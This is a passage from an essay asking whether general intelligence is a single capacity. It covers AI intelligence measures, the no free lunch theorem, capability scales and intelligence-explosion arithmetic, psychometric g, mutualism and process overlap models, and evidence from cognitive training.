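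The choice of reference machine causes another problem, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a maze takes 10 bits to describe and a card game takes 13, so the maze has eight times the weight. One agent scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and another scores the reverse. If the card game has a weight of 1, the maze expert wins by 7.3 to 1.7. On a reference machine that swaps the two lengths, the card player wins by the same margin.

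Changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, equal to the length of a program that translates between the machines. This hardly matters for a description a million bits long, but each extra bit in K halves the weight, so 10 extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but they admit that nobody has an elegant solution. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that no weighting of tasks is uniquely correct therefore also applies to the formula.

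*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for Legg and Hutter's formula. I think this objection has some merit, because preferring simple explanations works only in a world that tends to be simple, and Legg and Hutter assume the world is like that.

### The no free lunch theorem

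Without an assumption of this kind, no method of searching or learning is better than any other. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that look for a good value of an unknown function by trying one input at a time. They proved that any two such programs do equally well after trying the same number of different inputs, on average over all possible functions on a finite set. The comparison ignores computing time. For example, a program that always moves downhill finds high points as well, on average, as one that moves uphill.

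A small example shows why. Three inputs, a, b and c, can each give either 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. Two programs search for an input that gives 1. One tries the inputs in the order a, b, c and the other in the order a, c, b.

| Values at a, b, c | Tries needed in order a, b, c | Tries needed in order a, c, b |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 |
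| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

A cleverer program could not do better. If it finds a 0 at a, four functions remain. Two of them have a 1 at b and two have a 1 at c, so the result doesn't help it decide where to look next. It also can't predict better than chance across the eight functions, because any rule for guessing the value at c from the values at a and b is right for exactly four of them.

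Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, have concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. If every method does equally well over all problems, a machine's gains on some problems must be offset by losses on others, which seems to prove the bundle view.

The reply is that some possible problems are more common than others in the actual world. Suppose the two functions that change value twice (0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1) never occur. The order a, c, b then needs 7 tries in total, while the order a, b, c needs 8. Guessing that c will match b is now right for four of the six remaining functions.

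As the number of inputs grows, the average over all functions becomes less like the world. There are not enough short programs to describe many functions briefly, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than a plain list of its values. Nearly all the functions in Wolpert and Macready's average are therefore patternless noise that nobody could learn. Legg and Hutter point out that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it does not weight all environments equally. The theorem also applies to evolution and to human brains, so if it ruled out every useful kind of breadth, it would rule out human breadth too.

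But this reply does not show that a general learner exists. Although Wolpert and Macready agree that nobody faces all possible functions equally often, they say that the existence of structure is no reason to prefer one algorithm over another. Someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm. They also report a similar theorem for averages over all possible *kinds* of structure. Mazes, proteins and gossip all have some structure. The theorem leaves open whether it is largely the same in all three, so that one learner could exploit it everywhere, or different in each, so that a good system would need separate methods.

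### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Legg and Hutter score an agent by what it achieves, regardless of what went into building it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that achievement alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience, and how different the new tasks are from anything it has met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) expresses this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that it required.

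Suppose a person learns a new board game to a decent standard in 20 games, and a program reaches the same standard after 20 million. Their skill is equal, but on Chollet's definition the person is much more intelligent, unless the person already knew a lot of similar games.

Chollet thinks human chess players have misled people into treating skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that would also work on other things. But a chess program might play well only because its programmers were intelligent. He therefore wanted tests made of tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen before, and he designed his ARC benchmark this way.

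Chollet's definition conflicts with Legg and Hutter's on the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine that converses by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a table, so long as it does well in a wide range of environments. For Chollet, a machine with all its answers built in has acquired no skill. Legg and Hutter also leave computing efficiency out of their definition. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They do count how quickly an agent learns from experience, since a slow learner misses rewards.

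We can't settle which definition is right by mathematics. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it, which seems sensible. Chollet's definition is more useful for studying transfer, because it concerns what a system can do beyond its preparation. But a fast learner isn't necessarily a general one, since a system could learn new board games very quickly and still be unable to learn to cook. Chollet deals with this by specifying a range of tasks, and he chooses the range that humans meet. A system with a separate fast learner for each part of that range could still do well.

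### Units of intelligence

We can say that one machine is twice as intelligent as another only if we measure intelligence on a scale with a true zero, as length has. Saying that intelligence is accelerating requires at least a scale with equal steps, such as degrees Celsius. IQ has no true zero, so an IQ of 150 does not mean 50% more intelligence than average. Its equal steps are a modelling choice, because test makers traditionally rank people by their total scores and then assign numbers so that the ranks fit a bell curve.

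Legg and Hutter's score has a true zero, where an agent earns no reward in any environment. An agent with twice another's score earns twice the weighted reward, but the ratio between their scores can change with the reference machine.

The curve behind Epoch AI's capability index is a modelling choice too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that other curves can fit the data just as well. Even after agreeing on a curve, researchers can present the result in several ways. Suppose four successive machines each double the previous one's odds of solving a typical benchmark problem.

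| | Index | Odds of success | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |
| Machine 2 | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% |
| Machine 3 | 3 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% |
| Machine 4 | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| Each gain divided by the one before | 1 | 2 | 0.67, then 0.59 |

Progress looks steady on the index, rapidly accelerating in the odds and increasingly slow in the benchmark score, although each column can be calculated from the others.

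This complicates the theory of the intelligence explosion, which depends on the size of Yudkowsky's k, the gain that each gain produces. If each of these machines had designed the next, k would be 1 when measured on the index, 2 in the odds and below 1 in the benchmark score. Chalmers's proportionality thesis also depends on the choice of measure.

Measuring ability in time does not avoid the problem. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time skilled people take. Minutes are a real unit, but they need not be proportional to ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that if they were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

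Claims about acceleration make more sense when they concern something people can observe directly. Forecasters can ask when AI systems will first do a particular research job without help, and how many months later they will be able to do a harder one. The time between model releases is a worse measure, since a company could split one improvement into a hundred small releases. A steep curve on an index is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, though none of this makes an explosion less likely.

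### Whether one efficient general algorithm exists

If efficiency doesn't matter, a general algorithm exists. Trying every possible answer will solve any problem with a finite number of answers and a way to check them. But finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes about 500,000 tries on average if you check names in random order, and at most 20 if you keep halving the list, which works only because the list is in order. AIXI is even less practical than trying every answer. Hutter proved that it eventually performs optimally wherever any general agent could, but no computer can run it.

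*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay its author calls exploratory, contrasts two possibilities. General intelligence is compact if there is an efficient algorithm for real-world problems that is not just a collection of narrow algorithms. Otherwise it is an ensemble, and a general system works by choosing, creating and combining specialists. AIXI isn't compact in this sense, even though its definition is short.

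If general intelligence is compact, a better prediction algorithm would improve predictions in every domain, while an ensemble would have to learn each domain separately. The author therefore expects AI to improve itself much more slowly if general intelligence is an ensemble. Part of the argument is that further gains in accuracy quickly lose value in activities that resemble betting, such as selling insurance. The author admits that this may not hold where the winner takes most of the reward.

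The essay allows an ensemble to create new specialists when it needs them, which makes the contrast with the unitary view less sharp. If one procedure creates the specialists for proteins, contracts and mazes, improving that procedure could improve all of them, which is close to what the unitary view predicts. The ensemble would be an obstacle to a broad intelligence explosion if each specialist needed its own data or research.

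*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) separates generality, a system's average performance over many tasks, from realism, the view that some hidden property of the system produces that performance. A high average score cannot show whether such a property exists. The paper rejects realism and recommends measuring only generality.

Their formal version of realism is too easy to satisfy, though. The hidden property can be a list of numbers of any length, and each task can depend on the list in its own way. With a hundred tasks, the list could be the hundred scores. The unitary view requires something much stronger, ideally a single quantity that raises every score as it increases.

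A formal definition can make the unitary view precise enough to test. If a single quantity determined every score, then, apart from luck, a test-taker who did better than another on one test would never do worse on a different one. AlphaGo beats people at Go and at nothing else, so no single quantity can determine the scores of both people and AlphaGo, though one could still come close to doing so among people. A definition cannot establish that such a quantity exists. Anyone can produce a ranking by choosing weights, as Legg and Hutter did, but that does not show that the ranking predicts scores on particular tests. The mathematics also leaves open the claims about a common cause, transfer and self-improvement.

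## What correlations among human test scores show

Whether one ranking can predict scores on many different tests is a question about data, and psychologists have collected such data on people for more than a century. The English psychologist Charles Spearman started in 1904 with children's performance in school subjects and their ability to tell musical pitches apart. He found these correlations:

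| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| Loading on the general factor | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. To explain them, Spearman proposed that each score depends on a general factor, g, shared by every subject, and on a specific factor unique to that subject. If he was right, the correlation between two subjects should equal the product of their loadings on g. Classics and music have loadings of 0.96 and 0.65, which multiply to 0.62, and their correlation is 0.63. The fit is rougher for maths and pitch, where the loadings give 0.50 and the correlation is 0.45.

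Spearman could also test, without using the loadings, whether one dimension was enough. If it was, the classics–maths correlation times the French–music correlation should equal the French–maths correlation times the classics–music correlation, because both products contain the same four loadings. The two products are 0.40 and 0.42.

### From one factor to a hierarchy

More data contradicted the theory. The psychologist Cyril Burt showed that some pairs of tests correlate much more strongly than a single shared factor allows. The same thing happened when a Scottish sample took an eleven-subtest version of the Wechsler adult scale, a standard IQ test. Block design (copying patterns with coloured blocks) has a loading of 0.70 on the general factor, and object assembly (putting together a kind of jigsaw) has a loading of 0.56. The general factor alone would give a correlation of 0.39 between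 them, but the actual correlation is 0.58. The two tests evidently both measure something spatial that a vocabulary test does not.

In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone replaced g with seven "primary mental abilities" that he took to be unrelated. But the abilities turned out to correlate, and he later allowed for that. Broad abilities that correlate positively have a general factor of their own. Spearman had reluctantly accepted that groups of tests share factors besides g.

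The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and arranged the results in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory span. The middle level contains eight broad abilities, including fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (using what one has learned). The top level is the general factor. Most researchers now accept some hierarchy like this, but *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* notes that they still argue about what the general factor means.

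The hierarchy's fit to test scores cannot show whether g is real. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, point out that the model with g at the top is a restricted version of a model in which the broad abilities simply correlate with each other, so any data that fit the hierarchy also fit the model without g. Researchers who prefer the hierarchy usually say that it explains these correlations, but it does so only if g stands for something real.

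### How large and how stable the general factor is

When large samples of people take varied tests, g usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in their scores. In the Scottish sample, which is typical, the 55 correlations between tests range from 0.14 to 0.72 and average 0.42, and g accounts for 48% of the variance. The tests' loadings on g range from 0.83 for vocabulary to 0.48 for quickly matching symbols to digits. Ranking people by g therefore predicts some abilities well and others poorly.

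The ranking does not depend much on which tests people take. In *Just One g* (2004), Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave 436 adults three test batteries developed by different psychologists. They extracted a general factor from each battery, and the correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. In 2008 they did the same with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. The correlations were at least 0.95, except for some involving a battery of only four very similar reasoning tests, which were as low as 0.77. These are estimated correlations between the underlying factors, corrected for the imprecision of the tests, so actual scores would agree less closely.

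The general factor may be weaker among more able people. Spearman reported that correlations between tests were higher in groups of lower ability, which he called the law of diminishing returns. Kovacs and Conway treat it as an established fact. They cite studies that found the same pattern when comparing countries, and others that found weaker correlations in later generations, which had higher scores. But van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, judged that researchers had not replicated the effect consistently. The effect is hard to test partly because a test that is too easy for able people correlates less with other tests in that group, whatever the structure of their abilities.

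If the effect is real, general ability matters less the more of it people have. This is a problem for the unitary view, because it makes general ability a weak basis for predicting what a far more able mind would be like.

### Thomson's model of many independent elements

The idea that overlapping abilities can look like a general capacity goes back to the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson in the 1910s. He supposed that the mind has a very large number of independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

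Suppose there are 1,000 uncorrelated elements, each with a variance of 1, and each test score is the sum of 500 of them picked at random. Each score then has a variance of 500. Any two tests share 250 elements on average, and with that overlap their covariance is 250. Dividing by the variance of 500 gives a correlation of 0.5. For three such tests, the variance-share formula gives a first component with 67% of the variance, even though the model includes no general ability.

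If one test uses a fraction p of the elements and another uses a fraction q, they correlate at √p × √q. This is the product of two loadings, as in Spearman's theory, so his check with pairs of correlations can't distinguish the two theories. On Thomson's theory, Spearman's loadings would mean that classics drew on about 92% of the children's mental elements and music on about 42%.

The general factor in this model is a person's total over all 1,000 elements. A test that uses half of them correlates with the total at √0.5, or 0.71. The total is real and useful for prediction, as a household's net worth is, but no part of the mind uses it. Raising one element by a standard deviation would raise the total by 0.03 standard deviations and improve scores only on tests that use that element.

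Sampling does allow some transfer. If practice on one test improved all 500 of its elements equally, the second test would gain half as much as the first. If practice improved only elements found only in the first test, the second would gain nothing. The correlation of 0.5 doesn't show which would happen.

*g, a Statistical Myth* contains a less tidy version of the model. Shalizi gave each of eleven imaginary tests a random number of abilities, some from a shared pool of 500 and some unique to that test. There were 2,766 independent abilities in total, and only three were used in every test. He then generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people. A single factor described 47.8% of the variance, and a standard statistical check gave no sign that a second factor was needed. The average over a thousand repetitions was lower, at 29%, which is below the usual human figure. Shalizi also notes that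 a single factor fits the imaginary data better than it fits real tests such as the Wechsler, which fail the same check. He does not offer the model as a serious theory of thought.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two leading defenders of g, objected to sampling as a theory of the mind. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, though a narrow test would be expected to draw on few elements. Some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage can also impair one ability and spare others, which would be surprising if every ability drew on elements from all over the mind. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that all of these findings are robust. The objections also apply mainly to random sampling. A mind whose elements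 came in clusters could show specific impairments and still produce positive correlations.

### Abilities that help one another grow

In Thomson's model, test scores correlate partly because psychologists can't test each element separately. If they could, the correlations would vanish. The correlations would remain in a model proposed by van der Maas and colleagues, in which separate abilities start out unrelated and help each other develop, a process called mutualism. For example, a larger vocabulary might help a child reason, and better reasoning might help the child work out the meanings of new words.

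They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where similar equations describe species that benefit from each other. The growth of each ability follows

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, added up over every other ability j.

- xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is changing.
- aᵢ is the ability's own growth rate.
- Kᵢ is the limit that the ability would reach without help, which depends on a person's genes and environment.
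- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. It is the same for everybody.

The first term alone gives an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and levels off at Kᵢ. The second term adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when the two terms cancel, and rearranging the equation shows that this happens at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others.

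Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew the limit on each ability independently, with an average of 3. When they set all the links between abilities to zero, the abilities didn't correlate. When they set every link to 0.05, the correlations came out close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. They got almost the same result by removing the links and making the limits correlate at 0.5, which is how g theory explains the correlations.

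Such weak links can do this because each ability is supported by fifteen others. At the steady state, an average person's abilities all satisfy x = 3 + 15 × 0.05x, which gives x = 12, four times the level that each would reach alone. Three quarters of any ability therefore comes from the other fifteen, so a person with a few high limits tends to do fairly well at everything. Two people with equal overall scores may have reached them differently, one through an unusually good memory and the other through language, and in the model no single quantity inside them produces those scores.

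The model can also produce Carroll's hierarchy. Van der Maas and colleagues divided the 16 abilities into four groups, with links of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. Explaining the simulated scores then required four group factors, which correlated with each other and so had a general factor above them.

Mutualism assumes separate abilities with separate limits, as the bundle view does, but it predicts that gains spread. If one ability's limit rises by 1 unit in the model with 16 abilities, that ability ends up 1.14 units higher and each of the others 0.19 higher. The total gain is 4 units, most of it outside the ability whose limit rose. Each unit gained in one ability adds 0.05 units to each of the other 15, or 0.75 in all, and those gains produce further gains at the same rate, so the total is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + ... = 4. This is the series from Yudkowsky's account of an intelligence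 explosion, with k = 0.75.

If the links were stronger than 1/15 (about 0.067), k would exceed 1 and the abilities would grow without limit. The ecologist Robert May called this kind of runaway growth "an orgy of mutual benefaction". Van der Maas and colleagues consider it unrealistic because human abilities level off, so they keep the links weak.

In this model, however, the abilities' final levels depend on their limits and the links between them, not on where they start. A course that raised somebody's reasoning score without raising its limit or strengthening a link would have no lasting effect. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore warn that training working memory or mental speed might not raise general intelligence, although both correlate with it.

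Some direct evidence suggests that cognitive skills help each other develop. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single developing g. Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8 in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019). Their simulations showed that a sample of that kind could have favoured the rival models if those had been true.

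These studies are better evidence than a single round of testing, because they show which ability came first. But the researchers didn't change anybody's vocabulary, so something else, such as good schooling, might raise vocabulary early and reasoning later. The studies also cover only two abilities, while the model has sixteen. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* notes that the links between abilities need not be strong or run in both directions, and that many can be missing. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to refute.

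If abilities become correlated by helping each other develop, the correlations should be weaker in very young children, whose abilities have had little time to do this. Studies of infants find weaker correlations than in older children, and scores in the first three years barely predict scores at 18. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that the general factor is already stable from about the age of three, which seems early if the correlations take all of childhood to build up. Stronger links between abilities would make the correlations appear sooner, as van der Maas and colleagues found in a simulation with links of 0.065. This is a reasonable answer, but researchers would have to measure the links separately to know whether it is correct.

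### Shared processes that act as a bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory builds on Thomson's model and is more specific. They propose that every test question needs some processes specific to its subject, such as recognising words or rotating shapes, and some executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. In the theory, scores correlate because tests in many subjects use executive processes. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that the theory includes several executive processes, none of which is needed for every question.

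Their formula for the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

P = Π eˢ/(1 + eˢ), multiplied over every domain that the question involves,

where s = Σ a(θ − b), added up over the processes in that domain. Here θ is the person's level on a process, b is the difficulty of the question in that domain, and a is how sharply success depends on ability. The sum means that, within a domain, strength in one process can make up for weakness in another. The product means that strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another, since a person has to pass each of them.

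Kovacs and Conway explain why g might be weaker at higher ability by arguing that weak executive processes limit performance on many kinds of questions. Suppose two people have a 90% and a 50% chance of getting the verbal part of a question right. If both have a 95% chance on the executive part, their chances of a correct answer are 86% and 48%, and the question separates them well. If both have only a 30% chance on the executive part, their chances fall to 27% and 15%, and their difference in verbal skill hardly shows, while any difference in executive skill would matter as much as before. In a group with weak executive processes, people therefore fail verbal, spatial and numerical questions for similar reasons, so the tests correlate strongly.

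The theory also explains why some tests have higher loadings than others. Repeating a list of digits backwards has a higher loading than repeating it forwards, presumably because reversing a list while remembering it takes more control. Tests that require people to remember things while doing something else correlate strongly with fluid intelligence, at 0.72 in one review of many studies and 0.85 in another. The neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues asked people to watch one of two streams of letters and digits and to switch when a signal appeared. People who scored above average on a test of fluid intelligence almost never neglected the signal, while nearly everyone more than one standard deviation below average did. Those who neglected it could still repeat the instruction correctly afterwards.

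A defender of g may feel that Kovacs and Conway have conceded most of the argument. One 2016 reply is titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory*. A handful of executive processes that matter for nearly all difficult questions is certainly closer to a common cause than Thomson's thousands of elements. But process overlap theory and g theory make different predictions about transfer. On Kovacs and Conway's theory, a person whose weak point was holding goals in mind would improve at many things if that process improved, while someone who already did it well would gain very little. Improving vocabulary would help only with verbal questions.

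### Replies from defenders of g

Defenders of g point out that a mere artefact would change with the choice of tests, while Johnson and colleagues found practically the same g in every varied battery. This finding does rule out truly independent abilities of the kind Thurstone originally proposed, because a mostly verbal battery and a mostly spatial one would then have produced different general factors. It doesn't rule out Thomson's sampling model. When tests are alike, the correlation between the factors of two batteries is the average correlation across the batteries divided by the average correlation within them. In Thomson's model both averages are 0.5, so the factors correlate perfectly because they estimate the same total.

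Shalizi suspects that test makers cause some of the stability, since they check new intelligence tests by seeing whether they correlate with old ones, which would exclude any ability that didn't. Kovacs and Conway reject this as an explanation of the positive correlations, because tests of working memory correlate with each other even though the psychologists who designed them never required it.

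Defenders also point out that g predicts performance at school and work. In a study of more than 70,000 English children, Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) found that g at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor of national exam results at 16. The link with job performance is weaker. An influential 1998 estimate of the correlation was 0.51, but Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) revised it to 0.31 after finding that earlier researchers had over-corrected their data.

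This evidence strongly supports the ranking claim and shows that g is meaningful. But a total over many separate abilities would also predict exam results, because exams draw on many abilities. Shalizi imagines adding ratings of physical fitness and good looks to an IQ score. The combined score would probably predict success in life better than IQ alone, but it would not measure a single capacity.

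The genetic evidence is harder to dismiss. Twin studies estimate the heritability of g at between 0.5 and 0.8, which is the share of the differences between people in the populations studied that genetic differences account for. Shalizi prefers a lower estimate of about 0.34 for IQ, and argues that heritability is irrelevant to whether g is a real trait. He points out that height and the level of certain fats in the blood are both heritable, so the sum of the two is also heritable, even though it isn't a real trait.

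That answers the point about heritability, but defenders can make the more specific point that the same genetic variants tend to affect different abilities. Javier de la Fuente and colleagues (2021) analysed genetic data on seven cognitive tests from UK Biobank, a very large British health study. A single genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance on average, ranging from 9% to 95% across tests. In Shalizi's example, height and blood fat have no such connection.

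Shared genetic influence means that separate environments and habits can't produce all the correlations, but it doesn't require a single capacity. In Thomson's model, two tests that share elements also share the genes behind those elements. In the mutualism model, a gene that raises only the limit for memory also raises reasoning, because memory helps reasoning grow. If separate genes affected each of the sixteen limits to the same extent, the genetic correlations between the finished abilities would be about 0.5, the same as the ordinary correlations. To explain why tests with higher g loadings also tend to be more heritable, van der Maas and colleagues had to assume that the genetic influences on the limits correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09.

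The common-cause claim would be much stronger if researchers had identified the cause. They have proposed mental speed, brain size, working memory and the efficiency of nerve cells, but none has won general acceptance. Kovacs and Conway considered the condition of the brain's white matter, the wiring between regions, a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variance in g. Van der Maas and colleagues say that a variable perfectly correlated with g would be the best evidence against their theory.

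Jensen thought that g reflected a property that affects all mental processes, such as their speed, and was not itself an ability or a mental process. Like the size of a neural network, that property would be a common cause of performance on many skills, but learning one skill would not improve the others through it, since learning French would not speed up the nerves.

The history of IQ scores also shows that large gains on one test need not spread to others. Average scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, the gains were as high as 15 IQ points per generation. On vocabulary and mental arithmetic, they were only 2 or 3 points in half a century, even though vocabulary and Raven's both have g loadings of about 0.8. Some defenders of g conclude that the gains had nothing to do with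 g. They may be right, but then a whole population can make large gains on one of the best tests of general intelligence without much general improvement.

### General factors in other animals

Similar correlations appear in animals that have neither schools nor language. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) tested 56 mice on five learning tasks, including mazes and telling smells apart, and found that a single factor accounted for 38% of the variance. By the variance-share formula, this corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.2. *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017), a review by Judith Burkart and colleagues, concluded that recent studies are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor reflects it, particularly in primates.

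Abilities also correlate in mice, so human culture can't be the only reason they correlate. This doesn't favour a single capacity, since a mouse's abilities could also overlap or help each other grow. A general factor within a species describes only the differences between its members. Even a perfect g among chimpanzees and another among humans would not show that humans are cleverer because they have more of the same thing.

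## What happens when one human ability is trained or damaged

Theories that fit the correlations between test scores about equally well can make different predictions about what else changes when one ability changes, so an intervention can tell some of them apart. If g is a real quantity inside people and something raises it, every test score should rise in proportion to the test's loading. In the Scottish sample, a gain of half a standard deviation in g would raise vocabulary (loading 0.83) by about 0.42 standard deviations and symbol matching (loading 0.48) by about 0.24. If intelligence is a bundle of skills, training one ability should improve that ability and perhaps a few closely related ones.

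Psychologists have tested this directly by training people's memory. Schooling and the rise in test scores across generations provide less controlled evidence, and brain injuries let researchers study the loss of an ability.

### Training working memory

Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind while using it. It correlates so strongly with fluid intelligence that training it seemed a promising way to improve reasoning. In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that such training did improve fluid intelligence. Their participants practised a task called dual n-back, in which a square appeared in changing positions on a screen while a voice read out letters. They had to say whether the current position or letter matched the one n steps earlier, and the task got harder as they improved.

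Jaeggi and colleagues trained four groups for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, at about 25 minutes a day, and compared them with groups that did no training. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, the training accounted for 7% of the variance in performance on the later intelligence tests. Jaeggi and colleagues also found that people who trained for longer gained more. Even the longest course took less than eight hours, so such gains would have been remarkable.

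The result was open to doubt from the start. One of the four groups took a different reasoning test from the other three, and a critic, Moody, pointed out in 2009 that scores improved only on the test those three groups took. The trained people also did no better than the untrained on reading span, a standard test of working memory, which is odd if their reasoning improved because their working memory did.

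The comparison groups were another weakness. People who have spent weeks on brain training know that the researchers hope for an improvement, so they may try harder on the second test than a passive control group, which simply waits. An active control group spends the same time on another plausible activity, such as searching for shapes on a screen. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* attributes the field's conflicting results mainly to the choice of control group.

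Comparing memory training with another demanding activity could hide its benefit, because that activity might improve intelligence too. A 2013 trial, *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, avoided this problem by also including an untrained group. Young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back, 20 sessions of a task that trained attention, or no training. Both trained groups improved substantially at their own task and kept the improvement for at least six months. Neither gained more than the untrained group on fluid intelligence, IQ tests, reading, mental speed or even other tests of working memory.

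A six-week online trial, *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, had much the same result. Several scores rose between the first and second testing, but by similar amounts in every group, including the people who were given nothing to do in between. The participants had probably just got used to the tests.

Meta-analyses show that the benefit of training shrinks quickly as tasks become less like the trained one. In a meta-analysis of 87 studies, summarised in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, people gained about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks, 0.3 on similar tasks and less than 0.1 on dissimilar ones.

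Some meta-analyses have been more favourable. Au and colleagues found a small gain in fluid intelligence from n-back training, and Karbach and Verhaeghen found gains from several kinds of training in old age. Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme objected that both meta-analyses had omitted studies that met their own inclusion criteria, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence*. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis in which active and passive controls gave similar results, which is evidence against attributing all the gains to the choice of control group. It also cites one in which the only notable transfer from n-back training was to other versions of n-back.

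Later evidence favours the sceptics. *Can we enhance working memory?* pooled 33 comparisons with 2,729 participants and estimated that working-memory training raises fluid intelligence by 0.007 standard deviations, about a tenth of an IQ point. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.6 IQ points to a gain of 1.8, so a one-point gain is possible but a large one is very unlikely.

### Chess, music and video games

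Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, looked beyond memory exercises. They distinguish near transfer, such as studying algebra and getting better at geometry, from far transfer, such as studying algebra and getting better at Chinese. They had combined 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, and found that near transfer occurs. The table gives some of their results for far transfer, in standard deviations. The last two columns leave out studies with passive controls and correct for publication bias, the tendency of studies with disappointing results to stay unpublished.

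| Training | Effect, all studies | Effect, active controls and corrected | Samples behind the corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 | 27 |
| Working memory, typical children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 15 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 | 34 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 | 17 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Exercise video games, older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 | 8 |

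Music lessons appeared to raise intelligence more than other kinds of training until researchers applied a stricter standard. Under that standard, the average effect across all types of training fell from 0.12 to 0.00, and Gobet and Sala conclude that "Far-transfer effects do not exist."

In 2019, 48 researchers in the field argued that different kinds of training will have different effects, so a single average could hide a programme that works. Gobet and Sala reply that the differences between programmes are no larger than chance would produce. They illustrate this with 30 invented studies from a textbook. The true correlation was 0.33 in every study, but because the samples were small, the results ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and a reader could easily have thought up theories to explain the differences.

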